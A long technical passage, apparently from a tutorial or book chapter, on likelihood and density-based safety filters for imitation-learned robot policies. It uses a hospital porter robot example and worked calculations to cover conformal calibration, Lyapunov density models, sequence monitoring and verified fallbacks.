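The minimum for reversing is still below ε = 0.01, so a filter that used only the minimum would still forbid the robot to back away. But the leftover probability, which goes to asking for help, is large here, so the low minimum isn't evidence that porters avoid reversing. In an ordinary corridor, the models agree and the leftover is close to zero, so a minimum of 0.005 for the ward does mean that porters avoid it. A filter should therefore report "forbidden" only when the leftover is small, and hand the decision to a person or a fallback when it is large.

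### Why averaging is less cautious

Averaging the models instead gives the ward a probability of 0.085, well above the threshold, because of one model with a weight of 0.1. A Bayesian imitator averages in this way. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that, in a new situation, such an imitator has too little data to rule out actions the demonstrator would never take, so it has to give them some probability. An optimiser can then seek those actions out.

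A relative threshold can also allow a wider range of actions where the policy has little data, because some policies become less certain there. *Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Model for Robotic Policy Imitation* (Pignat and Calinon, 2019) presents a robot policy whose spread grows with distance from the demonstrations. If a policy's distribution over speeds is bell-shaped, τ = 0.3 allows every speed within 1.55 standard deviations of the mean. If the standard deviation grows from 0.1 to 1 metre per second in an unfamiliar place, the permitted range widens from 0.16 to 1.55 metres per second on either side of the mean.

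Pignat and Calinon instead used the spread to blend the imitation policy with another controller. The blend weights each command by its precision, which is one divided by the variance. Suppose the imitation policy outputs 1 metre per second, and a fallback controller outputs 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Near the demonstrations, where the imitation policy's standard deviation is 0.1, the precisions are 100 and 4, and the robot moves at 0.96 metres per second. Far from them, the imitation policy's standard deviation is 2, its precision falls to 0.25, and the robot slows to 0.06 metres per second. This works only if the fallback is safe far from the demonstrations.

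### What the guarantee requires

If the demonstrator's true policy is among the models the imitator keeps, the minimum m(a) can't exceed the true probability of a, because the true probability is one of the values it is taken over. A filter that blocks actions with m(a) below ε then blocks every action the demonstrator takes with probability below ε. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true policy stays among the kept models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. With w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, this lower bound is 99%.

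The result covers environments that never reset and demonstrators who act partly at random. It doesn't cover a demonstrator's unsafe habits, since the true probability of driving too fast towards the blind corner is 0.70. It also requires the true policy to be on the list of models from the start, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. If every model treats the glow as sunlight, the lowest probability any of them gives to continuing is 0.90, and the robot drives towards the fire without asking.

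Choosing α is also difficult. It should be far smaller than w, which the designer doesn't know, but a smaller α keeps more models and so produces more requests for help. Watching the demonstrator for a while before deployment usually helps, because it increases the weight of the true policy.

Requests become rarer over time. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all future steps is at most

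(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because the sum of θ³ over all steps is finite, θ must shrink towards zero, but the total number of requests can still grow without limit. For example, setting θ = 1/√t at step t keeps that sum finite, but would produce about 2,000 requests in the first million decisions and about 20,000 in the first hundred million.

The bound is far too large to use for planning staffing. In a simulated test, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had the imitator choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, using about half a million models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. If the models start with equal weights, the formula gives a bound of about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Averaged over 20 runs, the imitator requested help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client ever quit. About three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it requested help with roughly 4% of recommendations.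 The test was designed so that the models included the true demonstrator, which a hospital can't arrange.

### Approximating it with an ensemble

Nobody can keep track of every plausible model of a porter, but a builder can train several reference policies on the same recordings, each from a different random starting point. The filter then uses the ensemble's minimum:

```
m(a)     ← lowest π_k(a|s) over the trained policies k
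leftover ← 1 − sum of m(a) over all actions
if leftover > limit:  return "ask for help"
if m(a) < ε:          return "forbidden"
return "allowed"
```

Taking the minimum across an ensemble makes false blocks more common, even in familiar states. Suppose the true probability of reversing is 0.015, and each policy has a 20% chance of estimating it below the threshold ε of 0.01. With five independent policies, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The builder therefore has to choose ε for the ensemble's minimum rather than reuse the value chosen for a single policy.

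The more serious problem is that the policies may all make the same mistake. If five policies were drawn independently from the plausible models, the chance that all of them missed an interpretation of the fire with a weight of 0.1 would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. By the 3/n rule, an ensemble needs about 30 policies for a 95% chance of including that interpretation, and about 300 for one with a weight of 0.01. Real ensembles probably do worse because, as Keller and colleagues note, their members often converge to similar functions.

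In their experiments, two policies disagreed more on altered starting scenes than on normal ones in 80% of comparisons, averaged over 17 kinds of change. Disagreement detected a blacked-out wrist camera every time, but mild camera noise in only 59% of comparisons. The two coverage scores from a single policy averaged 81% and 86%, and the one that needed less computing took 0.8 minutes to score 500 starting situations, compared with 38.8 minutes for the ensemble.

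Cohen and colleagues say in their 2024 paper that approximating the pessimistic imitator efficiently is still an open problem. They call ensembles a possible step in the right direction, but are reluctant to recommend them where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that an ensemble's members cover every relevant interpretation of the data.

A builder can look for shared mistakes by leaving one kind of situation out of training, such as every recording with a stretcher, and then checking whether the policies disagree on those recordings. If they agree on the wrong action, their agreement in front of a fire gives little reason to trust the action they choose. If they disagree, the result is encouraging for stretchers, but the builder can only run this test on situations that somebody has already recorded.

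## Setting the threshold

The examples so far have mostly used ε = 0.01, which is only a round number. A builder can instead calculate a threshold from held-out records. With recordings of porters at work, the builder can set a threshold that limits false blocks. To limit missed unsafe actions, the builder also needs records that someone has labelled as safe or unsafe.

### A quantile of the porters' own actions

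Suppose the builder sets aside 99 of the porters' decisions before training, then scores each by its log probability under the trained policy. The filter blocks any action that scores below the fifth lowest of these scores. If a porter's next decision comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. The filter blocks it only if it takes one of the five lowest places, so the probability of a block is at most 5%. If the porters act safely, the false-block rate has the same limit.

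A threshold at the k-th lowest of n held-out scores blocks at most k/(n + 1) of new decisions. A 5% limit needs at least 19 held-out decisions, because with 18, even a threshold at the lowest score would give a limit of 1/19, or 5.3%. A 1% limit needs at least 99.

Ties between scores make the actual rate lower. In 99 decisions from the corridor state, porters enter the ward about 0.5 times and reverse about 1.5 times, so the fifth-lowest score usually belongs to waiting. The filter then allows waiting but forbids reversing and entering the ward, which together make up 2% of porters' actions. With 999 decisions and a 1% limit, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, which usually belongs to reversing, so the robot can still reverse.

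The argument requires the 100 decisions to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent decisions from one source meet this condition, but decisions from the same trip don't, so the builder should draw one at random from each trip. Reusing training decisions also breaks exchangeability, because the policy tends to give them higher probabilities than new ones. The threshold is then too high, and the filter blocks too much.

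The 5% is also an average over the sets of 99 decisions that the builder might have collected. About one set in 40 gives a threshold that blocks more than 10% of the porters' decisions. A builder who wants more certainty about one filter can use the second-lowest score as the threshold, which blocks at most 5% of their decisions for about 96% of sets.

### What a false-block rate leaves out

A filter can stay within a 5% limit on blocked actions and still block every emergency stop. The policy that can't recognise a person stepping out gives hard braking a probability of 0.003, so the filter blocks it every time, which adds only 0.3 percentage points toward the limit.

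One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each kind of situation, which requires at least 19 held-out decisions of each kind for a 5% limit. *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (2026) calibrates a rarity score separately for each starting condition. The score measures how far a short sequence of movements is from its ten nearest neighbours in a bank of the policy's usual actions. The method puts 70% of the available actions in the bank and uses the other 30% to convert the distance into a percentile. It then uses the percentile as a soft preference in its search for new behaviours, not as a hard filter.

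The quantile also doesn't limit how many unsafe actions the filter misses. All 99 scores come from porters doing their normal work, so the same threshold might stop all of a route planner's dangerous proposals or none of them. The 5% doesn't apply to the planner's safe proposals either, because porters may take those actions much less often.

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) included a likelihood filter among its baselines and tested it at three thresholds, measuring both collisions and how much the filter changed the proposed controls. At each step, the program searched 200 random actions for a replacement whose density under an imitation policy met the threshold. Among the baselines, only this filter at its strictest threshold kept collisions rare, and it had to change the controls a great deal. If no candidate met the threshold, the program carried out the original action, so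 an even stricter threshold could have made the filter ineffective.

### When someone has labelled the violations

Labels allow the builder to limit unsafe actions directly. Suppose the acting policy proposes 100 actions, and a reviewer marks each one as safe or as a violation without the robot having to carry it out. For a given threshold, each proposal has a loss of 1 if it is a violation and the filter allows it, and a loss of 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only remove losses, so the builder can choose the lowest ε for which

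(allowed violations + 1) / (100 + 1) ≤ 0.05.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next proposal as an allowed violation because its label is not yet known. The threshold can therefore allow four violations among the 100 proposals (5/101 = 0.0495) but not five (6/101 = 0.0594). If the 100 proposals and the next one are exchangeable, the probability that the next one is both a violation and allowed is at most 5%. This method is called *conformal risk control*. Like other conformal methods, it derives its guarantee from held-out records and exchangeability, without assuming that the model behind the scores is accurate.

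For example, suppose 12 of the proposals are violations. Five have reference probabilities of 0.30, 0.12, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.02, and the other seven are below 0.01. A threshold of 0.01 allows five violations, one more than the limit of four. The builder has to raise the threshold to just above 0.02, which also blocks any safe proposal below that level.

The limit is on violations as a share of all proposals, including those the filter blocks. If the filter allows 20 of 100 proposals and four of those 20 are violations, the violation rate is 4% of proposals but 20% of the actions the robot takes. The builder might prefer to limit the share of allowed actions that are violations, but a higher threshold can increase that share by removing mostly safe actions. Blocking ten more safe actions would raise it from 4/20 to 4/10.

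*Conformal Policy Control*, by Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), extends the method to losses of this kind. Its procedure starts at the safest setting and stops before the first one that fails. The risk is then at most the chosen tolerance plus a term that depends on how quickly the loss changes with the threshold. The search alone does not guarantee that the risk stays within the tolerance, and the paper gives an example with three records in which the risk is 1.5 times the tolerance. The limit also assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the threshold, which is not strictly true of a hard cut-off because the loss jumps when an action crosses it.

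The labelled proposals have to come from the current acting policy, so the designers need new labels each time they retrain the planner.

### Using the safe policy's records for a new policy

The main method in *Conformal Policy Control* reuses labelled records from a policy that is already safe enough, π₀, so it doesn't need new labels. It also needs an optimised policy, π_t, which the designers may have trained in any way. The method limits how far the robot's behaviour moves from π₀ towards π_t.

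Take the porters' frequencies in the corridor as π₀, and suppose that the designers have trained π_t for speed. It enters the ward with probability 0.60, continues with 0.38, slows down with 0.01, and waits and reverses with 0.005 each. The ward is 120 times as likely as under π₀. If each of the porters' ward trips counts 120 times, the estimated ward rate is 0.005 × 120 = 0.60, which is correct for π_t. In general,

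average loss under π_t = average over π₀'s actions of (π_t(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) × loss.

If a builder uses this formula to estimate the risk of many candidate policies and deploys the boldest one that looks safe, the choice favours candidates whose estimated risk happens to be too low. Prinster and colleagues therefore include this selection step in the calibration.

Their candidates form a single family with one adjustable number, β:

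π^(β)(a|s) is proportional to min(π_t(a|s), β × π₀(a|s)).

This *clipped policy* caps the optimised policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The result is the safe policy at the smallest β, where every action hits the cap, and the optimised policy once β is large enough that no action does.

To check a candidate, the builder gives each recorded decision a weight, π^(β)(a|s)/π₀(a|s). Suppose the porters' 1,000 corridor decisions are the calibration records and only the five ward trips are violations. At β = 10, the ward's capped probability is 10 × 0.005 = 0.05, and the other four actions keep a total of 0.40. Rescaling makes the ward 0.05/0.45 = 0.111, so each recorded ward trip has a weight of 22.2. (The increase is 22-fold even though β is 10, because the cap applies before rescaling.)

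The five ward trips have a total weight of 111, and all 1,000 decisions have a total weight of 1,000. The builder then adds the next decision as a violation with the largest possible weight, 22.2, so the estimated risk is (111 + 22.2)/(1,000 + 22.2) = 0.130.

| β | Probability of continuing | Probability of entering the ward | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
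| 3.5 | 0.91 | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| 120 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.643 |

In the first row, all weights equal 1, so the check gives the same value as it would for unweighted records, (5 + 1)/1,001. With 100 equally weighted records and a tolerance of 0.05, the check again allows at most four violations.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the builder searches upwards from the smallest β and stops at about 3.5. The order matters because the estimated risk may not rise steadily with β. A search down from the largest β might stop at a value that passed by luck, even though smaller, safer values would have failed.

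A likelihood filter with ε = 0.01 forbids the ward altogether, but the clipped policy enters it in 4.2% of decisions, about eight times as often as the porters did. The optimised policy can use the whole tolerance, so 0.05 is too high for a builder who would not accept violations in 5% of decisions.

### What the guarantee promises

The guarantee requires that the safe policy's own expected loss is at most the tolerance, α, and that every loss lies between 0 and some maximum B. If the weights are exact, the expected loss of the deployed policy is then at most

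α + B × K × δ.

K is the most that any record's unnormalised weight can change when β changes by one unit, and δ limits how much the chosen β changes on average when one calibration record replaces another. With B = 1, K = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, a tolerance of 0.05 gives a limit of 0.06. The smoothness condition is easier to check here than in the previous method because it concerns the two policies' probabilities, which the builder knows, rather than how the environment responds.

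The weights become harder to compute once the robot has acted under several successive policies. The exact formula sums over every order in which the records could have arrived, which is impractical. Prinster and colleagues treat all the earlier policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. The theorem doesn't cover these approximations, so the evidence for them is experimental.

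### Drawing actions from the clipped policy

The rescaling step is easy for five actions but impossible to compute for something like all sequences of 32 symbols. *Rejection sampling* makes it unnecessary:

```
repeat:
    a ← random action from π_t(·|s)
    u ← random number between 0 and 1
until u ≤ β × π₀(a|s) / π_t(a|s)
return a
```

At β = 3.5, the program accepts a proposal to enter the ward with probability 3.5 × 0.005/0.60, or about 3%, and accepts all other proposals. It needs 2.4 proposals per action on average. When β is small, it is more efficient to draw proposals from π₀ and accept each with probability π_t/(β × π₀), capped at 1. The loop always ends with an action for the robot to carry out, unlike a filter that only returns "forbidden".

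The method needs an optimised policy that gives every action some probability. If a deterministic planner puts all its probability on the ward, clipping reduces that probability but leaves the other actions at zero, so rescaling raises it back to 1 whatever β is. A builder would have to add some randomness to such a planner before β could limit it.

### Tests of the method

Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on two kinds of task. In the first, a learning program repeatedly chose which records to add to its training data, to improve its predictions on new records. The three datasets covered robot arm movements, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. The program tended to choose records for which its predictions were uncertain. The researchers added an artificial constraint that was more likely to forbid those records, and started the program with mostly permitted ones. With a tolerance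 of 0.2, policy control kept violations at the target while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the constraint.

In the second task, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed changes to sequences of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32. The researchers scored the sequences with an artificial function that mimicked the structure of biological molecule design problems, and some sequences were classed as infeasible. They first trained the model to imitate improvements found by a simple search program, which produced the safe policy. They then optimised the model over several rounds using the scores.

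Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose to nearly 80%. The method controlled this share, and scores still improved. Tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better scores than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences.

These results show that the calibration works when the optimised policy has a strong tendency towards violations. But a violation in either task only wastes an attempt, and a tolerance above 0.6 would be too high for a robot near patients. At a tolerance of 0.001, even a calibration set with no violations would need at least 999 equally weighted records, and more if the weights were uneven.

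### Limits of the average

The guarantee holds on average across situations and possible sets of calibration records. If stretchers appear in 4% of decisions, a robot could break a rule every time it meets one and still satisfy a 5% limit. Prinster and colleagues say such a guarantee is useful for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but is less informative about a particular action in a particular situation.

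The mix of situations also has to stay the same. The weights correct for changes in how the robot chooses its actions, but not for a new building or a night shift. After such a change, the builder may have to recalibrate or accept some excess risk.

The third condition is that the starting policy is safe enough. If reviewers label full speed before the blind corner as a violation, the porters' risk there is 0.70, so their policy doesn't count as safe at any tolerance below 0.70. The published procedure falls back on the safe policy when even the smallest β fails the check. A program that uses this procedure should report that failure separately, or the robot may keep speeding while people believe its policy is calibrated.

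### Ratio thresholds chosen in other ways

Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the training set*, had already used a likelihood ratio as a filter, but they left the cut-off to the user. They wanted to detect when an optimiser had moved so far from its training data that the model predicting its success was no longer reliable. They trained a classifier to distinguish training examples from the optimiser's designs. If ρ(x) is the probability it gives to x being a design, its training loss is lowest when

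ρ(x)/(1 − ρ(x)) = (density of x among the designs)/(density of x in the training data).

An output of 0.9 therefore means x is nine times as dense among the designs. A builder could use the same method on a diffusion policy, whose action probabilities are hard to compute. But *Conformal Policy Control* warns that errors in an estimated ratio invalidate a conformal guarantee.

Damani and colleagues tested the classifier on about 5,000 designs for the outer shell of a virus that delivers gene therapies. According to the prediction model, every design would form a working shell, but a shrinking share did so as the optimisation went on, and the ratio rose. The researchers then removed designs whose ratio was above a cut-off and picked the 100 with the best predictions from the rest. At several cut-offs, these 100 included the best design in the dataset. When the researchers loosened the cut-off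 further, defective designs displaced better ones.

The researchers could see which cut-offs worked because they had measured all 5,000 designs. A hospital that chose its cut-off this way would first have to let the robot make the unsafe moves.

*LRT-Diffusion* (Sun and Cheng, 2025) sets the threshold of a ratio test from a chosen false-alarm rate. Its diffusion policy has two versions of the final layer, one trained on all the recorded actions and the other on only the 20% with the best estimated outcomes. At each denoising step, the policy adds the log ratio of the two versions' probabilities to a running total, and it shifts towards the version trained on the best actions only when the total approaches the threshold. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the totals for actions generated with the version trained on all the actions.

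With n generated actions, the true rate exceeds the target by at most √(log(2/ζ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − ζ. For n = 5,000 and ζ = 0.05, this margin is 1.9 percentage points, so with a 5% target the true rate is at most 6.9% with probability at least 95%.

A false alarm here causes an unnecessary move towards the "good" version, which may be harmless. In simulations of walking robots, the test often reduced the share of actions far from the recorded ones. On one hopping task, the share was 1.8% with the test and 6.3% when the program instead pushed actions towards higher estimated reward. On one walking task, however, the share was higher with the test (10.8% against 5.3%), and the robot earned about a quarter as much reward.

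The false alarm rate also depends on both versions having the same amount of random noise. When Sun and Cheng tripled the noise of one version without recalibrating, a 1% target produced false alarms in 4.6% of cases. Even with the correct noise, a 10% target produced false alarms in only 0.05% of cases in the same test, so the calibration could also be far too strict.

Sun and Cheng base their threshold on the Neyman–Pearson lemma. For two fully specified distributions, a threshold on their likelihood ratio detects samples from the second at least as often as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. If the second distribution is uniform, the ratio depends only on the first, so the test becomes an absolute threshold on the first distribution's probabilities. A plain likelihood filter is therefore the best possible test for telling a porter's actions from uniformly random ones. If the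 acting policy picks the ward on purpose, the best test would also use that policy's probabilities, but it would still only detect whose action it was, not whether the action was safe.

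## Applying the filter over a sequence of actions

A threshold that works for one decision may not work as well over a whole trip. In the corridor example with five actions, a filter with ε = 0.01 blocks only 0.5% of the porters' own decisions, the ones that enter the ward. But if a trip contains 50 such decisions and they are independent, the chance that the filter blocks at least one is 1 − 0.995^50, or 22%. The filter can also miss unsafe behaviour that builds up over several actions. Even if every action passes, the robot can reach a place where no acceptable action is left, or spend several minutes doing something no porter would do.

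### Allowed actions that lead to dead ends

Suppose the porters' recordings stop whenever the robot reaches the loading bay, because a colleague takes over there by hand. At the junction before the bay, the robot can drive into it (action 1) or return to its charging point (action 2), where it can stay parked. Of the state-action pairs in the recordings, 50% are action 1 at the junction, 20% are action 2 at the junction, and 20% are staying parked. Each action inside the loading bay accounts for at most 0.1%.

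If the filter requires a probability of at least 0.1, both actions pass at the junction. Action 1 then takes the robot into the loading bay, where no action passes the filter and the robot may be standing in the path of a lorry.

The percentages here are joint probabilities, P(s,a), which measure how often the data contain a state and an action together. A likelihood filter normally uses π(a|s), which only compares the actions within one state. Those probabilities always sum to one, so the most likely of five actions in the loading bay has at least 0.2, however few recordings there are. A filter on π(a|s) with ε = 0.1 would therefore let the robot keep driving in a place it knows almost nothing about. Since

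log P(s,a) = log P(s) + log π(a|s),

a builder who wants to detect this dead end has to add a density model of the states, which may itself give unfamiliar states a high density. A filter on π(a|s) alone can still run out of actions if the list is long, as with 200 equally likely headings.

*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a diagram of states joined by arrows and coloured by density. A check on the current density allows two actions, but one inevitably leads to states below the limit, while the other never does. The remedy is to score each action by the lowest density the machine will have to pass through afterwards.

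### Scoring the worst step still to come

In control theory, a Lyapunov function gives each state an "energy" that a controller can always keep from rising. Kang and colleagues replace the energy with a score based on the data. If f(s,a) is the state that follows action a, a Lyapunov density model is a continuous function G(s,a) that meets two conditions:

- for every s and a, some next action a′ has G(f(s,a), a′) ≤ G(s,a)
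- G(s,a) ≥ −log P(s,a)

Suppose the robot takes an action with G ≤ −log c. By the first condition, some next action also has G ≤ −log c, so if the robot keeps choosing such actions, it will always have another one available. By the second condition, each of these actions has P ≥ c, so the robot can stay at or above the density limit c forever.

Many functions meet both conditions. The one that forbids least is

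G(s₀,a₀) = the minimum, over all future action sequences, of the largest −log P(s,a) along the way, including the present step.

For the junction, with a limit of −log 0.1 = 2.30, this gives:

| Action | Score now | Worst later score | G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: enter the loading bay | 0.69 | 6.91 | 6.91 | forbidden |
| 2: return to the charging point | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | allowed |

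Nobody has to list every future sequence to compute G. The program starts with G(s,a) = −log P(s,a) and repeats the update

G(s,a) ← max{ −log P(s,a), min over a′ of G(f(s,a), a′) }.

After one update, action 1's score rises from 0.69 to 6.91. If the dead end were ten steps away, the program would need ten updates, because each update moves a low density one step back along the path.

Checking the density of a planner's next few steps doesn't solve the problem in general. Kang and colleagues construct an example on a number line. The machine starts at 0 and earns reward for moving right. Half the recordings go left to −10 and stay there. The other half go right to 10, where the player takes one of, say, 1,000 actions at random and the recording ends. Each recorded state-action pair has probability 1/22, except the random actions at 10, which have probability 1/22,000 each.

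A planner that looks ten moves ahead accepts the path to the right, since all ten moves have probability 1/22. After the first move, the recordings contain only further moves right, so the planner has to continue to 10, where every action is nearly unknown. A planner that looked further ahead would avoid this path but fail in the same way on a longer line. The Lyapunov score rejects the first move.

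### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds when each action has only one possible outcome and the program knows the outcomes and the density exactly. In practice, the program learns G from recordings. Kang and colleagues bound the resulting error, and the bound grows with the error in fitting G and with how much the density can rise again after a low point.

The practical version can also multiply future scores by a discount γ below 1, which weakens the limit over time. Even with no other errors, the guarantee after t steps is log P ≥ γ^(−t) × log c. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed minimum density falls from 0.1 to about 0.002 after 100 steps.

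The guarantee also covers only familiarity, so G can be low for an unsafe habit such as taking the blind corner at full speed.

### Experiments on staying near the data

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: moving a one-legged hopping robot to a target, landing a spacecraft on a pad, and dosing insulin to keep a patient's glucose near a set level. The training data contained about 8.5 million, 1.65 million and 1 million transitions, respectively. At each step, a planner drew 1,024 to 8,000 random actions and chose the one with the best predicted reward among those that passed the constraint. They compared the Lyapunov score with a plain density limit, a limit on disagreement among five models of the machine's motion, and no constraint, using five random seeds per task.

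With the best threshold for each method, the Lyapunov score earned the most reward on all three tasks. The unconstrained planner rarely succeeded. Results depended heavily on the threshold: the hopper fell over at a lax setting, reached the target at a middle one, and stood still at the strictest.

The comparison probably favours the Lyapunov score somewhat. For the hopper and the spacecraft, the researchers assigned very low density to the points where an episode ended early before they trained G. Many of those points are crashes and falls, so G contained information about failure that a density model trained only on the recordings would lack.

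Later work still scores the worst future step but changes what is scored. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, plan inside a learned model that predicts what the robot's cameras will show next. Such a model can wrongly predict an escape from an unsafe situation. In one example, a simulated car drove into an obstacle that the training data never covered, and the model predicted that the car would reappear somewhere safe. The researchers therefore treat a prediction as a failure when an ensemble of predictors disagrees too much about it, and train a fallback policy to avoid both these cases and known hazards.

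They tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack without dropping the top one, over 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Failed | Succeeded safely | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Known hazards only | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 28% | 71% | 1% |
| Known hazards and low density | 24% | 66% | 10% |
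| Known hazards and ensemble disagreement | 20% | 72% | 8% |

The filter trained on successful runs most resembles a likelihood filter, because it treats everything outside those runs as a failure. It prevented about a third of the failures, while a filter that added labelled hazards and a better measure of unfamiliarity prevented about half but overrode about 38% of the arm's actions. Seo and colleagues give a statistical guarantee for how often the novelty check accepts familiar predictions, but not for the safety of the whole system.

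*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) applies a similar score to a policy that is already trained. The policy generates several possible trajectories, and the program compares them by their least familiar step and selects one where that step is most familiar. It then gives the policy a piece of that trajectory as an example to follow. Across 12 simulated navigation tasks, this lowered one policy's average safety cost from 1.18 to 0.895, with almost no change in reward. A cost of 1 or less counts as safe. On one task, the cost rose from 1.12 to 1.27.

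Han, Kim and Lee attribute the improvement to expert demonstrations that mostly stay in safe regions, so that familiar states are usually safe. Their walking and hopping tests are consistent with this. The method reduced a humanoid's failure rate from 20% to 10% when it used expert data, but a hopping robot failed every time, with or without the method, when the data came from a mediocre policy.

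### Adding up the log probabilities

A robot can also stay in familiar states, take only allowed actions, and produce a sequence that no porter ever would. Suppose it waits 50 times in a row in the corridor and blocks the way to a fire exit. Each wait has probability 0.08, so each passes ε = 0.01. If the steps are independent, the total log probability is

50 × log 0.08 = −126 nats.

The log-probabilities of fifty actions drawn from the reference policy would add up to about −43 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 6.2. The robot's total is 13 standard deviations below that average.

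A program can monitor this while the robot moves by comparing each action's score with its expected value. If h(s) is the policy's entropy in the current state, the running total is

S ← max(0, S − log π(a|s) − h(s)).

Each wait adds 2.53 − 0.86 = 1.66 to S. If the alarm level is 18.7, which is three standard deviations over 50 steps, the twelfth wait sets off the alarm. The zero in the formula keeps S from going negative, so earlier ordinary actions can't offset later waits. Without it, 100 ordinary "continue" actions would lower S by 51, and the alarm would not go off until the 42nd wait after them.

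The running total detects a sustained series of mildly unusual actions that each pass the single-step threshold. It scores one sequence as it happens, whereas a budget on total KL divergence limits the policy that produces the sequences.

The builder can set the alarm level with the same quantile method used for the single-step threshold, applied to the highest value of S on each held-out trip. Seo and colleagues also calibrate their novelty threshold on whole trajectories.

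Dependence between steps can also make the total wrong. Porters who wait for a stretcher keep waiting until it has passed. If they follow one wait with another 95% of the time, the true log probability of 50 waits is log 0.08 + 49 × log 0.95, or about −5, and the sequence is ordinary. A reference policy whose input includes neither the stretcher nor its own last action will assign each wait a probability of 0.08, giving a total of about −126 and a false alarm. Before relying on a running total, the builder should check that the policy's input includes enough recent history.

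### Sequences that are too likely

The most probable sequence of 50 actions in the corridor is to continue 50 times. Its total log-probability is −18 nats, and porters would produce it only about once in 55 million attempts, because they nearly always slow down or wait at some point. A robot that always takes its most likely action would continue every time and might never give way to anyone.

No lower limit on the total can catch this, so the builder also needs an upper limit, as in the two-sided density test for unfamiliar images. A second running total with the signs reversed can provide it. Each "continue" adds 0.51 to this total, so with the same alarm level of 18.7, the alarm goes off after 37 of them. On a long empty stretch of corridor, this would be a false alarm unless the policy gives continuing a probability close to 1 when the corridor is empty.

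Totals also ignore the order of the actions. A robot that alternates between continuing and slowing down 25 times has a total of −49, within one standard deviation of the average, although its jerky driving could make a porter walk into it. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) handle such patterns with explicit rules in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. One rule forbids moving left, right, left and right in succession, and another forbids four moves in the same direction. A small state machine tracks how much of a forbidden pattern the agent has completed, and the program rejects the action that would finish it. Someone has to think of each pattern in advance, but the rules don't need probabilities.

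### When every action is blocked

If the filter returns "forbidden" for every action, the robot will still do something, even if it only rolls forward under its own momentum. The builder has to choose what the robot does in that case.

The program can try the planner's next-best action until one passes, as Quint and colleagues do. Their experiments always had an acceptable action left. If none is left, the program can carry out the most likely of the rejected actions, but in the loading bay, only one recording may support that action. Kang and colleagues use a better fallback, in which a separately trained policy picks the action with the lowest G when no sampled action passes. This is meant to lead the machine back towards familiar states. However, the policy learned from the same recordings and is least reliable far from them.

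A fixed default action, such as reversing, doesn't rely on the learned policy, but it can be unsafe in some surroundings. For example, reversing is a poor default at night, when staff park beds behind the robot.

Stopping is the usual default for slow machines, but it takes time and space, and a stationary robot can itself be an obstacle. A robot that brakes from 2 metres per second to a stop within one metre takes one second. A stretcher approaching at 3 metres per second covers three metres in that time, so the robot has to start braking when they are at least four metres apart.

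A robot that asks a person for help needs something safe to do until the answer comes. It may also ask too often for a person to answer every request. If it makes ten decisions a second and the filter blocks 0.5% of them, it will ask for help 180 times an hour. A pessimistic imitator asks less often as it gains experience, but it also needs a demonstrator who is available when it asks.

### Verifying the fallback before it is needed

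Once every action is blocked, it may be too late to find a safe one. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues therefore verify a fallback before each step of a robot arm, so that one is always available. Their program computes the next short movement and a full stop after it, then determines everywhere that nearby people and objects could be in that time, given a maximum speed. The arm makes the movement only if it would stay safe throughout both the movement and the stop. Otherwise, it follows the stopping motion verified one step earlier.

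The same order of checks works with a likelihood filter:

```
next ← predicted state after the proposed action
if the action fails the likelihood check:       use the verified fallback
if no fallback can be verified from next:       use the verified fallback
otherwise:                                      carry out the action
```

The fallback must bypass the likelihood check. In the example where a person steps out in front of the robot, a reference policy that can't recognise the person gives hard braking a probability of 0.003, so a filter with ε = 0.01 would block the action meant to prevent a collision.

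The fallback also affects how well the policy performs afterwards. Römer and colleagues compared braking along the arm's planned path with a filter that steers the arm away from moving objects. Over three simulated tasks, the arm succeeded in 69% to 72% of attempts with braking, about the same as with the safety check turned off, and in 4% with the steering filter. They attribute the difference to steering the arm into states that the demonstrations don't cover. They also left speed out of the policy's inputs so that a slow or stopped arm would not look unfamiliar. If a reference policy's training data include no stopped robots, the filter might block every attempt to start again.

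The proof depends on limits on measurement error, the arm's tracking error and the speed of nearby objects. It also depends on what counts as safe. Under the stricter of the two rules that Römer and colleagues use, the arm must be completely still whenever contact is possible, so a stationary robot in front of a stretcher would count as safe.

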